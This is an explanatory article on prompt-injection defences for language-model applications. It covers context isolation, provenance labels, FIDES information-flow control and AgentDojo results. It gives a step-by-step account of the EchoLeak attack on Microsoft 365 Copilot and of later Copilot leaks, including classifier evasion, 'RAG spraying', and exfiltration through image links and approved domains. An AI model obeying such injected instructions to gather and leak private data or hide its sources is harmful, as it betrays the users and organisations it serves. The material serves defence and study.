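# Cross-cutting defences for language-model applications: provenance, context isolation, structured outputs and red teaming

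## How language-model applications mix instructions and data, and the controls used against it

A language-model application is a program that sends text to a large language model and uses the output, for example by showing it to a user, storing it, or running a command based on it. Mail assistants, coding agents and customer-service chatbots all work this way. The developer and the user write part of the input, but much of it may come from emails, web pages and documents written by strangers, and the model receives everything as one sequence. Prompt injection exploits this with text that makes the model follow an attacker's instruction. The injection is direct when the attacker types the text into the application, and indirect when the text arrives in content that the application reads.

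*SoK*, a survey of the field by Damianakis and Psounis (2026), represents the model's input as a triple ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), u is the user's message, and d is the data (retrieved documents, tool results and stored memory). The developer wants the model to follow s and u and to treat d only as material. An injection is text that an attacker places in u or d and that the model treats as a high-authority instruction. A jailbreak, by contrast, is an attack on the model's own safety training. Getting a shop's support bot to recommend a competitor is an injection rather than a jailbreak, because it breaks only the shop's rules. *SoK* cites one scan that found more than 12,000 injections across 1.2 billion web addresses.

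### One request to a mail assistant

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a task in which a user asks a mail assistant to answer an email with the information its sender wants, drawing on other recent mail. This task passes through every stage at which something can go wrong.

In the first stage, taking input, most designs trust the typed request because a user gains nothing by attacking an assistant that has only the user's own access. Pasted text is the exception, since it puts someone else's words into the trusted part of the prompt.

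The application then retrieves content, in this case the email and the results of an inbox search. This step brings in untrusted content, meaning any text an attacker could have written or altered. The attacker only has to send a message or a calendar invitation. Microsoft (2025) notes that the attacker can hide the instruction in white text on a white background or in non-printing characters, though an ordinary text file also works.

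The application then joins the system prompt, the request and the email, and sends the combined text to the model. If the email also contains a sentence asking for any password-reset messages, the model may act as though the user had asked for them. A model call only produces text, so no one has been harmed yet.

The harm usually starts when the application calls a tool. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) describes how this usually works. The application's developer instructs the model to write a line such as `action:search_email(...)` when a task needs a search. Ordinary code scans the output for that pattern, runs the search and puts the results into the next prompt. An attacker can trigger the command with a plain English sentence, which the model turns into the command and which is harder to filter than the command itself. The search results are also emails,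 so they give outside text a second way into the prompt.

At the output stage, the reply carries the private data out, perhaps encoded in characters that no human reader will notice. An assistant without permission to send anything can still leak data by including an image whose web address contains it. The user's browser requests that address to display the image, which sends the data to the attacker's server. EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, took data without the victim clicking anything. Attackers can also use the output for phishing, since a link sent from the user's own account passes the checks that catch forged senders.

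The last stage is operating the service, which involves keeping logs, updating software and fixing faults. At this stage, an attacker can tamper with a software package that the assistant depends on, without using the prompt.

### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Programmers have met this confusion before in databases that take commands in a language called SQL. A careless program builds each command by joining its own code to whatever a visitor typed. If the command looks up a user's account by name, a visitor can type `tom' or '1'='1` into the name field. This closes the quotation mark early and adds a condition that is true for every row, so the database returns everybody's account.

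The standard defence is the prepared statement, described in the *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a foundation that publishes guidance on software security. The programmer first defines the whole query with a placeholder for the name, as in `WHERE user_name = ?`, and the program supplies the name afterwards. Because the structure of the query is already fixed, the database looks for a user whose name is literally `tom' or '1'='1`.

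This works because SQL has a grammar, which lets a parser assign every character either to the command or to a value. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that natural language has no such grammar. Developers also train models to follow instructions wherever they appear. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C traces the problem to the model itself, which only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens so far. An application can wrap an email in markers and tell the model to treat it as data, but the model processes the markers and that instruction as tokens like any others.

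David C prefers to think of the model as a "confused deputy", the security term for a privileged program that a less privileged party tricks into using its powers. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable", so designers have to reduce the likelihood and damage of attacks they can't rule out. This is a judgement about how current models work, not a proof that no future model could do better. Still, Damianakis and Psounis report broad agreement in the field, as of October 2026, that prompt injection can be contained but not, in practice, solved.

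### In-band and out-of-band defences

An in-band defence works on the model or on the text it reads. In Microsoft's spotlighting, a typical example, the application marks outside text by putting random delimiters around it, inserting a special character between its words, or encoding all of it. The application then uses the system prompt to instruct the model not to follow instructions in the marked text. Classifiers that scan for injections and training the model to resist them are also in-band defences. These measures lower the odds of a successful attack.

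An out-of-band defence is code outside the model that applies whatever the model outputs. If a rule forbids mail to addresses outside the company, the code blocks such mail even when an injection has completely taken over the model. Microsoft makes nearly the same distinction between "probabilistic" and "deterministic" defences, and prefers deterministic ones where they are available. The guarantee covers only what the rule forbids, so this rule would still allow a message asking a colleague to approve something dangerous.

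Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, tested both kinds of defence on two small, older open-weights models, with 156 attack episodes for each combination of defence and model. A warning in the prompt reduced how often the smaller model followed the injected instruction from 67% of episodes to 65%, and the larger model from 86% to 55%. Spotlighting combined with a detector reduced these rates to 12% and 0%, respectively. The out-of-band defence was a monitor that allowed only actions tied to the user's task. The models still proposed the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of episodes, and the monitor let through 1.3% and 7.7%.

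On the larger model, the in-band combination performed better. However, Aljumaily and colleagues used a static test, with a fixed set of attacks written in advance, so the result does not show how the defences would perform against adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs and tunes against the particular defence in place. They examined persistent attackers only in simulation, where they assumed that in-band defences weaken with repeated attempts. The simulated collapse of those defences therefore mostly reflects that assumption.

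### Attack success, utility and AgentDojo

Studies of these defences often report the attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the application carries out the attacker's goal, and utility, which is the share of legitimate tasks that the application completes. Neither is much use alone, because an assistant that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but completes no tasks. The attack success rate also does not reflect severity, so a false sentence in a report counts the same as a change to factory equipment. When Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a model that always obeys the attacker, the task-bound monitor let at least one unauthorised action through in 23% of episodes, but the average harm was 0.69 on a scale of 10 because the actions were minor, such as writing a permitted report with false contents.

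The usual benchmark for agents (models that call tools in several steps) is AgentDojo (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It simulates four workplaces, each with working tools and made-up data: an office suite with mail and calendar, a Slack messaging workspace, a travel agency and an online bank. It includes 97 user tasks, such as counting today's appointments, and 27 attacker's goals, such as sending a security code to the attacker's address. AgentDojo pairs every user task with every attacker's goal in the same workplace, which gives 629 security cases, though *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900 combinations.

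In each case the attacker's text sits where a stranger's text would naturally appear, for instance in the body of an email. After the run, ordinary code inspects the state of the workplace to see whether the mail went out or the money moved. Debenedetti and colleagues decided against a language model as judge because a good injection might hijack the judge as well. They report three figures:

- benign utility, the share of user tasks solved with no attack present;
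- utility under attack, the share of security cases in which the agent solves the user's task without adversarial side effects;
- targeted attack success rate, the share of security cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

Debenedetti and colleagues intended researchers to add their own attacks to the AgentDojo framework, and warned that it is extremely easy to build a defence that stops a specific attack. Much of the field has still used it as a static test. Narisetty and colleagues object that the headline results for out-of-band defences come largely from fixed sets of attacks, the same kind of evidence that made in-band defences look strong until adaptive attacks broke twelve of them.

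### Two meanings of provenance

Some controls prevent hostile text from steering the application, some limit what a steered application can do, and some detect the attack or the weakness it exploits.

A provenance label is a tag that records where a piece of data came from, and therefore how far the application may trust it or who may read it. The application attaches the label when it takes input or retrieves content, and keeps it attached as the data moves. The label limits harm only when a later rule uses it, for example to block email to an address that came from an untrusted document. FIDES, a Microsoft research design, computes how labels combine when data mixes.

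Trust labelling is weakest when the labels are first assigned. Narisetty and colleagues describe the usual scheme, which trusts the system prompt and the user's own words and treats everything else as untrusted, including tool results, memory and the output of other agents. If a user pastes in text from elsewhere, the scheme wrongly labels it as trusted. They expect real deployments to fail mainly at boundaries like this, where someone has to decide who each span of text came from.

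Build provenance, a different control with a similar name, is a signed record of which source code and build process produced a software package. It applies while people operate the service, when someone installs or updates a component. *Generating provenance statements*, from npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, explains that the record links a package to its source code and build instructions, and that a public log keeps the signature. The wider standard, SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), defines graded levels of protection against tampering between source and package. Build provenance detects a package built from code other than the published source. It doesn't protect against a producer who puts malicious code into the source, and npm warns that a package with provenance may still be malicious. It also doesn't affect what an email can make a model do.

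### Context isolation, structured output and the dual-model pattern

Context isolation means keeping untrusted content out of the context of the model that chooses actions. It acts at the model call and prevents hostile text from influencing that choice. Sometimes the application does not need to fetch the text at all. For example, a booking assistant needs the free slots in a calendar but not the event descriptions, which other people may have written.

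In 2023, Willison proposed the dual-model pattern for assistants that have to read mail. A privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools. A quarantined model can read untrusted content but has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes material between them. When the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the privileged model outputs a command to fetch the email and store it as `$VAR1`, which the controller carries out. The privileged model then outputs a command to summarise `$VAR1`. The controller inserts the email's text, sends it to the quarantined model, and stores the summary as `$VAR2`. The privileged model receives only confirmation that the job is done. It then outputs an instruction to display `$VAR2`, and the controller shows the user the summary.

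The privileged model thus never receives text the attacker wrote. Willison allowed one exception, for answers that code can verify, such as one category from a fixed list. This is structured output, meaning model output that the application forces into a fixed format or checks against one. It limits harm because a yes or no has no room for a new instruction, though looser formats leave more room. The answer can still be wrong. If a quarantined model reports whether each file is an invoice, an attacker can get a hostile file counted as an invoice but can achieve nothing more.

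Willison called the whole proposal "pretty bad", meaning that it is complicated to build and awkward to use, and that one programming slip which leaks untrusted text to the privileged model undoes it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues add a limit that no careful programming removes. If the quarantined model drafts a reply, the attacker's text can shape the draft, and the controller will send it unread. They list five other patterns, all meant to make it impossible for untrusted input to trigger a consequential action:

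- In the action-selector pattern, the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never receives their results.
- In plan-then-execute, the model settles its list of tool calls before the application fetches outside text, which can then alter the contents of a call but cannot add one.
- In map-reduce, a separate model call without dangerous tools handles each document, and a final step combines the narrow answers.
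- In code-then-execute, the model writes a program that calls tools and passes untrusted text to quarantined models; CaMeL, from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, is built this way.
- In context-minimisation, the application deletes the user's prompt once it has served its purpose, so that an injection in it cannot shape the final answer.

These controls do not solve the problem for some tasks. For example, a user may want the assistant to read an email and, if it is a meeting request, add the meeting to the calendar. This task requires outside text to influence an action. Narisetty and colleagues consider this requirement the deepest open problem in the area.

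### Checks on actions, and the work of running the service

A policy check is a rule in ordinary code that allows or blocks a proposed action before it takes effect. It applies to tool calls and output, and limits the harm from an injection that has already worked on the model. For writing such rules, David C recommends a principle from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: a model that processes text from some party should have no more privileges than that party. For example, an assistant reading a stranger's email should not be able to delete the user's mail, because the stranger can't. Microsoft uses policy checks on output to block image addresses and certain untrusted links that could leak data.

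When no rule can decide, the application can ask the user. In Outlook, Copilot drafts a message, but the user has to approve and send it. Willison doubted that approval would work in an assistant that asks constantly, because people learn to click "OK" as fast as possible. Even an attentive user will miss data hidden in non-printing characters.

The remaining controls belong to the operating stage. Red teaming means attacking one's own system, manually or with software, to find weaknesses for other controls to fix. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, describes how Google does this for Gemini in Gmail and Docs. Human teams attack while acting as realistic users, automated systems generate and refine attacks in bulk, and staff reproduce and catalogue each new weakness. Google then generates variants of the attack and runs them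 with and without a given defence to measure its effect.

Monitoring means recording and examining what the live application does to detect attacks under way. David C advises logging tool calls and possibly the model's full input and output, and watching failed calls in particular, because attackers usually need several tries to get an injection right. In incident response, operators who have found an attack cut off access, revoke keys, repair the flaw and restore what was damaged. They need to act quickly because the attack may already have done harm. Gavish notes that Google can change a rule in its central policy engine faster than it can retrain a model, which gives out-of-band controls a practical advantage in an emergency.

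Set against the stages of the mail assistant's run, the controls fall out as follows.

| Stage | Prevents hostile text from steering the application, or makes it less likely | Limits the harm | Detects the attack or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking input | Context-minimisation | Provenance labels | Injection classifier |
| Retrieving content | Not fetching text the task does not need | Provenance labels | Injection classifier |
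| Calling the model | Context isolation; spotlighting; special training | Structured output | Logs of input and output |
| Calling a tool | Plan settled before retrieval | Policy check; user approval | Alerts on failed calls |
| Showing or sending output | None | Policy check on links and images; user approval | Logs of output |
| Operating the service | None | Incident response | Red teaming; monitoring; build provenance |

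## Microsoft 365 Copilot: how the EchoLeak attack passed a chain of filters

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant in Outlook, Teams, Word and Microsoft's other office programs. When an employee asks a question, Copilot searches their mailbox, files, Teams chats and company SharePoint sites (internal web pages and document stores), and puts passages that seem relevant into the model's prompt. Only employees can use Copilot, but the emails it searches can come from anyone.

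In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, an attack in which a single email made Copilot send private data to an outside server. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the researchers' own account. "Zero-click" means that the victim does not have to click a link or approve anything. The attack works when the victim asks Copilot an ordinary question that is close enough to the subject of the attacker's email for Copilot to retrieve it.

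### The email and the injection classifier

The email contained only text, so a mail scanner had no malicious attachment to find. Microsoft's first specific control was a classifier designed to catch what it calls cross-prompt injection attacks (XPIA) before they reached the model.

Aim's researchers got past the classifier by writing the instructions as if they were for the email's recipient, without mentioning AI, assistants or Copilot. Business mail is full of requests to look things up and pass them on, so a classifier that flagged every such request would also block a lot of legitimate mail. Ravia considers such an email inherently difficult, though not impossible, to detect, and adds that there are few good collections of real injections for training a classifier.

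### Retrieval into the same context as private files

Copilot next had to retrieve the email. Such search systems commonly represent each passage as a point in a mathematical space and fetch the passages whose points are nearest to the question's. A short email has only one point, so few questions will land near it, but a long email is split into chunks that each have their own point. The researchers therefore sent a long email with sections on common workplace subjects, such as onboarding and leave, and repeated the instructions in each. They call this "RAG spraying", after retrieval-augmented generation, the practice of feeding search results to a model. Ravia reports that Copilot then retrieved the email for questions on various topics, but gives no success rate.

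The control at this stage was access permission, which limited Copilot to what the user could read. This stops one employee from using Copilot to see another's files, but it did not stop EchoLeak, because the attack used the user's own access. Copilot put the attacker's email into the same context as internal documents, and the email contained an instruction to pick out the most sensitive information in that context. That information could include the chat history, any file Copilot had fetched, and the names of the user and the organisation.

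Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation" and regards it as the core of the attack. Untrusted text makes the model use trusted data without the user's consent, which is a case of the confused deputy problem.

### Removing links from the answer

Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out in *EchoLeak*, an academic study of the case, that Copilot could not send email by itself. The attacker therefore needed another way to get the data out. The attacker's instructions made Copilot write a link to the attacker's server with the stolen data in the web address, so that clicking the link would deliver them.

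Microsoft used code outside the model to remove links to external sites from Copilot's answers before the user could click them. Copilot writes its answers in Markdown, a plain-text formatting notation that has more than one way to write a link. The filter caught the usual form, in which the address directly follows the link text, but missed a form in which the address appears elsewhere in the answer. The chat window displayed both forms as working links.

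This gave the researchers an attack that needed one click. They removed the click by having Copilot write an image instead of a link, because browsers load images automatically and the filter had the same gap for images.

### The browser's limits on outside connections

The browser still blocked the image request at first. Microsoft's page used a content security policy, which lists the domains from which the browser may load images. Most of those domains belonged to Microsoft, and the attacker's server was not on the list.

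The researchers then looked for an approved service that would fetch an outside address on request. They found one in SharePoint, but it worked only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. A Teams service had no such condition. The browser contacted Teams, as the policy allowed, and Teams contacted the attacker's server with the stolen data still in the address. The policy governs only the browser, so it can't control what an approved server does next.

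Copilot normally names its sources, which might have alerted the victim. The email prevented this by telling its "recipient" never to refer to it, for compliance reasons. According to Reddy and Gujral, the victim would have seen something like a broken link or image.

### Severity, fix and known exploitation

Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May and published an advisory on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711. The advisory, which exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces, lists the flaw as fully mitigated and not exploited, with no customer action required. Ravia also reports that Microsoft confirmed the flaw affected no customers. Customers could do little to check this themselves, because a victim would have noticed little.

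Microsoft scored EchoLeak's severity at 9.3 out of 10 (critical). The US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5 (high), according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Both scores are based on the attack needing no privileges or user interaction.

The fix is less well documented. Reddy and Gujral describe changes that strip images and the overlooked type of link from outside content before the model receives it. They also mention reports of new options to restrict Copilot's use of external communications, and warn that an attacker can encode instructions in other ways.

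Sources disagree about how new the attack was. Ravia describes it as the first practical attack on a language-model application that criminals could have used. Willison (2025) considers it an extended variant of data-stealing injections already seen in a dozen products. The strongest case for its novelty is the narrower claim that the victim didn't have to direct Copilot to the hostile content and the attacker could take anything in the context.

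### Microsoft's layered defence

In July 2025 Microsoft published an account of its layered defences against indirect prompt injection. The company assumes that some injections will succeed and tries to prevent them from doing harm.

| Layer | What it does | Type |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions intended to make injection harder | Probabilistic |
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text so that the model can tell it from the user's request | Probabilistic |
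| Prompt Shields | Uses a classifier to detect injections, and sends alerts to the customer's security team | Probabilistic |
| Data permissions | Keep Copilot away from files that the customer has labelled as sensitive | Deterministic |
| Blocking known exfiltration routes | Stops images and certain untrusted links from carrying data out | Deterministic |
| User consent | Requires the user to approve an action, such as sending a drafted email | Not classified by Microsoft |

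The probabilistic layers are all in-band defences, a kind that adaptive attackers have repeatedly broken. User consent is partly deterministic and partly probabilistic, because code can enforce the pause but the decision depends on the user's attention. It would not have helped against EchoLeak, because displaying an image does not require the user's approval.

Microsoft defines a deterministic defence as one that guarantees that "a particular attack" will not succeed. The word "particular" matters because both output controls that EchoLeak passed were deterministic. The link filter removed every link written in the form it covered, and the browser blocked every domain not on its list. Microsoft also writes that when someone reports a leak, it examines the whole class of flaw, including variants, a policy tested by the flaws disclosed in 2026.

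Data permissions work even when defenders don't know how an attacker would get data out, because Copilot can't leak a file it can't read. Ravia believes that no administrator's setting could have prevented EchoLeak. That is consistent with using labels, which reduce what an attacker can take but don't stop the attack. They protect only labelled files, and they also prevent Copilot from using those files to answer legitimate questions.

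Microsoft lists FIDES separately, as research towards future defences.

### The leaks of 2026

The closest repeat of EchoLeak's output failures came in June 2026. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack on Copilot's enterprise search that began with a link to Microsoft's own website. The link contained a search query, which Copilot treated as instructions. Copilot then searched the victim's mail and wrote an answer containing an image whose URL held the result.

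Microsoft's code wrapped the finished answer so that the browser would show any image command as plain text. But Copilot displays its answer while still writing it, so the browser had requested the image before the code wrapped the answer. The content security policy then failed as it had in 2025, this time because the approved domain was Bing, whose image search fetches pictures from outside addresses.

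SearchLeak needed one click. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* (2026) reports that Microsoft scored its severity at 6.5 because of the click, while the National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5 because it judged that no user interaction was needed.

In August, Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) disclosed a one-click leak in the consumer version of Copilot. A link again supplied the instructions, but the attack sent the data out through Copilot's feature for fetching and summarising web pages. Copilot made the request itself, so a rule about which images the browser may load did not apply. Varonis also found that a hostile web page could write instructions into Copilot's permanent memory, where they remained after a password change. Microsoft shipped the fix on 18 August, about eight months after Varonis reported the flaw, and Varonis had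 seen no evidence of attacks.

Other researchers found more ways to leak data from Copilot. In Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, Johann Rehberger describes a leak through Copilot's HTML preview. Microsoft has patched it.

On 3 December 2026, the team behind EchoLeak, now part of Cato Networks, published three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot (Simonovich, 2026, *ReLeak*). Each begins with an email that the victim need not open. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reports that the data left through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code that Copilot ran. It adds that a documented block on outgoing traffic from Copilot's code sandbox did not work. Microsoft fixed the three vulnerabilities between 17 September and 15 November, and Cato knows of no real attacks that used them.

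Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, quotes the verdict of Cato's researchers that "too little progress has been made". Cato sells AI security products, so it has an interest in saying so. But the verdict has some support in Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026), which reports that the image attack sent its data through Bing, as SearchLeak had. Microsoft had patched SearchLeak by mid-June but fixed the first ReLeak attack only in September, so a route through Bing stayed open for at least three months after Microsoft learned of the problem.

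### Missing isolation or a missing output check

Ravia places the fault in the context, where a stranger's email could act on private files. Reddy and Gujral similarly argue that EchoLeak would fail "by design" if Copilot never used mail from unknown senders to answer questions about internal projects. One objection is that the attack had to pass every control in turn, so any one working output control would have stopped it. Varonis makes this point about SearchLeak, in which every step was necessary.

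For EchoLeak, the reply is mostly right. A filter that handled every form of link and image would have stopped both the one-click and zero-click versions. A tighter content security policy would have stopped only the zero-click version, because restricting image sources does not prevent a user from following a link.

Reddy and Gujral also provide a table that seems to favour output controls. They rate strict content security policies and lists of permitted addresses as effective against zero-click theft, and rate both "prompt partitioning" and a default of using only internal sources as failures. The table is weak evidence because they ran no experiments, and the rating for internal sources contradicts their own statement that EchoLeak would fail by design with that default. Their prompt partitioning also just puts tags around outside text and tells the model not to obey it, which is an in-band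 defence and not context isolation.

If Copilot had used the dual-model pattern, with a quarantined model reading each email separately, the attacker's email could still have made that model write an image link. But the link could have carried only the contents of the attacker's own email, because the model would have read nothing else. If the model had read several emails together, the link could have leaked the contents of the others.

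Willison describes the conditions for this kind of theft as a "lethal trifecta" of private data, hostile text and a way to send data out. Removing any one of them prevents the theft, so isolation and output control can both work in principle. Output control is difficult because defenders must find every way to send data out. Since EchoLeak, researchers have taken data out of Copilot through Bing, an HTML preview, a saved file, executed code and a web fetch. ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, sent the data directly from the service. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that such a theft might leave no trace in the user's browser or the company's own monitoring. Researchers reported that ShadowLeak worked every time in repeated controlled tests.

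Isolating private files from incoming mail would have protected them from EchoLeak and all three ReLeak attacks, whichever route the attacks used to send data out. Missing isolation therefore better explains why leaks that start with an email keep recurring. Isolation would not have stopped SearchLeak, or the CoSnitch leak that began with a link, because the hostile text in both arrived as the user's own query, which the usual labelling scheme marks as trusted. To stop these, Copilot would have needed to ask the user before running a query from a link, or to control what data left afterwards.

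Output controls also don't stop an attacker from influencing what Copilot tells the user. The instructions that CoSnitch planted in memory could make Copilot describe a known security flaw as harmless, without sending any data out.

Isolation makes Copilot less useful. Reddy and Gujral propose that Copilot answer from internal sources by default and use outside material only when the user explicitly asks for it. An employee checking a supplier's email against an internal contract would have to ask Copilot to use the email. That would put the email and the contract back in the same context, unless a quarantined model read the email first.

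## FIDES: labels, hidden variables and fixed answer formats in one agent

FIDES (Flow Integrity Deterministic Enforcement System) lets an agent use outside text alongside private data, for example to check a supplier's email against an internal contract. It uses ordinary code to track where each piece of data came from. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the design and tests it on AgentDojo.

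In FIDES, as in other agents, a planning model chooses the tool calls. FIDES labels the data, hides untrusted results from the planning model, provides a quarantined model to read them, and checks tool calls against a policy. Costa and colleagues assume that the user, the system prompt and the tool descriptions are trustworthy, and that an attacker can alter what the tools fetch and observe the effects of some calls.

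### Trust and secrecy labels

Every piece of data carries a provenance label with two parts. The integrity part is either trusted or untrusted. The confidentiality part can be either public or secret, or it can be the set of people who may read the data, which suits email and shared documents better.

When the agent produces something new from several inputs, FIDES computes the new label with an operation called the join, written ⊔. The join is the least restrictive label that is still at least as restrictive as every input:

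- trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted
- public ⊔ secret = secret
- {A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {B, C}, because only people who may read both inputs may read the result.

The join can prevent a leak even when there is no attacker. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered mail. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't supposed to know the figures yet, has written to ask about them. Once the agent has read both emails, the permitted readers of anything it writes are {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so it can't reply to Marco on its own. If Priya had copied Marco in, the result would be {Alex, Marco} and the agent could send the reply.

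It is hard to tell which parts of a prompt influenced a model's output, so FIDES labels the output with the join of the labels on everything in the model's context. This is safe, but once the planning model has read one email from a stranger, every later tool call counts as untrusted, and a strict policy would block most useful actions for the rest of the task.

### Variables and the quarantined model

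To avoid this, Costa and colleagues adapted Willison's dual-model pattern. FIDES hides a tool result behind a variable name, such as `#read_emails_0`, only when the result has a more restrictive label than the planning model's context. If the application trusts an email's date but not its body, the planning model receives the date and a variable name for the body.

If a user asks the agent to send their top three emails to a colleague on Slack, the planning model calls `send_message` with `#read_emails_0` as the message, and the code replaces that variable with the emails' text. The text is untrusted, but the decision to send it and the choice of recipient came only from the user's request, so both keep their trusted label.

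The planning model has two tools for working with hidden content. `query_llm` sends a question about a variable to the quarantined model, and code stores the answer in another variable. `inspect` puts a variable's content into the planning model's context, which then takes on the variable's label.

### The policy check before each tool call

Before each tool call, the code compares the labels with the policy for that tool. Costa and colleagues describe two basic rules. The first permits a consequential call only if the call and its arguments are trusted. The second permits the agent to send data out only if everyone who would receive it is allowed to read it. The second rule still protects the data when an injection steers the agent, but it doesn't prevent the steering.

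The AgentDojo tests used a looser policy. For tools such as `send_money`, it required only that the decision to make the call be trusted, and ignored the labels of the arguments. An agent could then pay a bill with an account number that the quarantined model extracted from an untrusted file. An attacker who can edit the file could redirect the payment without changing the agent's plan.

By default, FIDES treats answers to the user as harmless and checks only tool calls. This leaves a gap relevant to EchoLeak, where the data left through an image in Copilot's answer. Costa and colleagues note that the check can run earlier where it is unsafe to assume answers are harmless. Microsoft suggests treating a link to an unapproved host as a public channel, so that the rule about readers applies to it.

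### Constrained decoding and the type of an answer

For some tasks, the planning model needs information about the hidden text. FIDES can limit that information by fixing the format of the quarantined model's answer in advance with constrained decoding, a way of forcing structured output.

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and software normally picks one according to those probabilities. In constrained decoding, the software first finds the tokens that could still lead to an output that fits the schema. It then masks the others by setting their probability to zero, rescales the rest to add up to one, and picks from those.

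Suppose the schema allows only `true` or `false`, but a hostile email has made the model likely to start its answer with "Ignore". The model might give "Ignore" a probability of 0.90, `true` 0.06 and `false` 0.04. Masking reduces the probability of "Ignore" to zero, however high it was, and rescales the other two to 0.60 for `true` and 0.40 for `false`.

Costa and colleagues add the answer's type to its label. They order types by how much information they can hold, so a yes/no value ranks below a choice from a list, which ranks below free text. A yes/no answer about an untrusted public email gets the label (untrusted, public, yes/no). A policy can allow a consequential action based on data with that label but not one based on free text from the same email.

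### A meeting request, step by step

FIDES works this way when an email has to influence what the agent does. In Costa and colleagues' example, the user asks the agent to read the top three emails, check them for a meeting request and, if there is one, create the calendar event.

A basic agent reads the emails and calls `set_event` for, say, Friday at 3pm with Alice and Charlie. That completes the task, but the planning model chose the call after reading strangers' text, so any of the three emails could have made it do something else. An agent that hides the emails in variables and never looks inside can't tell whether to create an event at all. FIDES takes five steps:

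1. The planning model calls `read_emails(number=3)`. The code stores the emails as `#read_emails_0`, with an untrusted label.
2. The planning model calls `query_llm` to ask whether the emails contain a meeting request, and sets the output type to yes/no. The code stores the answer as `#query_llm_0`.
3. The planning model calls `inspect` on `#query_llm_0` and receives true or false. If it is false, the task ends here.
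4. If it is true, the planning model calls `query_llm` again to extract the details of the event in the format that the calendar needs. The code stores them, still hidden, as `#query_llm_1`.
5. The planning model calls `set_event(#query_llm_1)`. After the policy check, the code fills in the details and creates the event.

This plan still breaks the rule that only trusted data may lead to a consequential call, because the yes/no answer came from untrusted emails. Costa and colleagues relax the rule for this case, reasoning that a yes/no value alone is unlikely to carry an injection.

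The attacker can now decide whether an event appears, but can't turn the task into a search for password resets. The attacker can also influence the event's details, because the planning model never reads `#query_llm_1` and its text goes straight into the calendar. A fake meeting with a malicious link in its description would reach the calendar unless the policy also restricted the arguments of `set_event`.

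### How much an attacker can pass through an answer

An answer with k possible values can give the planning model at most log₂ k bits of information, where one bit is the information in a single yes or no. If the planning model asks n such questions, there are kⁿ possible sequences of answers, so the answers give it at most log₂(kⁿ) = n × log₂ k bits in total. This bound also holds when later questions depend on earlier answers, because there are still at most kⁿ possible sequences.

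| What reaches the planning model | Possible values | Maximum information |
|---|---|---|
| One yes/no answer | 2 | 1 bit |
| One choice among three tasks | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| One score from 0 to 10 | 11 | 3.46 bits |
| Ten choices among three tasks | 59,049 | 15.8 bits |
| Twenty yes/no answers | 1,048,576 | 20 bits |
| 100 characters of plain English text | 95¹⁰⁰ | 657 bits |

The last row assumes the 95 printable characters of a standard keyboard. Many small answers together can reveal a secret as well as steer the agent. Twenty yes/no answers are enough to identify any six-digit security code, so a policy that releases yes/no answers about secret data should limit how many it releases.

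The labels in FIDES don't track how many bits the answers carry in total. Two yes/no answers can carry two bits, but the join of their types is still yes/no, so a policy that accepts yes/no values will accept the fiftieth just as it accepted the first. *Trident* (2026) describes a design that sets a limit on the total number of bits and counts each answer toward it. Asking whether a message contains an invoice uses 1 bit, and asking which of three known vendors sent it uses another 1.58. The design also counts list lengths, optional fields and the order of items, unless it hides them, because an attacker can use these to send information even when each item has a fixed set of values.

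The number of bits limits the attacker's choices, but the harm depends on what those bits control. An attacker who controls one bit can do far more damage if it decides whether a large payment goes out than if it decides whether a meeting appears in a calendar.

### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues ran AgentDojo with GPT-4o, using an attack in which the hostile text names the tools the agent should call. The basic agent carried out 152 genuine injections. FIDES carried out 21 without policy checks and none with them. The 21 succeeded because, without the checks, nothing stops the planning model from inspecting an untrusted variable and following the instructions inside.

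The zero depends partly on how one counts. AgentDojo's own code recorded three successes against FIDES with policy checks, all in the Slack workspace. Costa and colleagues examined the recorded successes by hand and excluded three kinds of case:

- The agent attempted the attacker's action but the policy blocked it.
- The policy allowed the action, such as creating a calendar event with no other participants.
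- The attacker changed only the wording of the answer, for example to recommend a particular place to visit.

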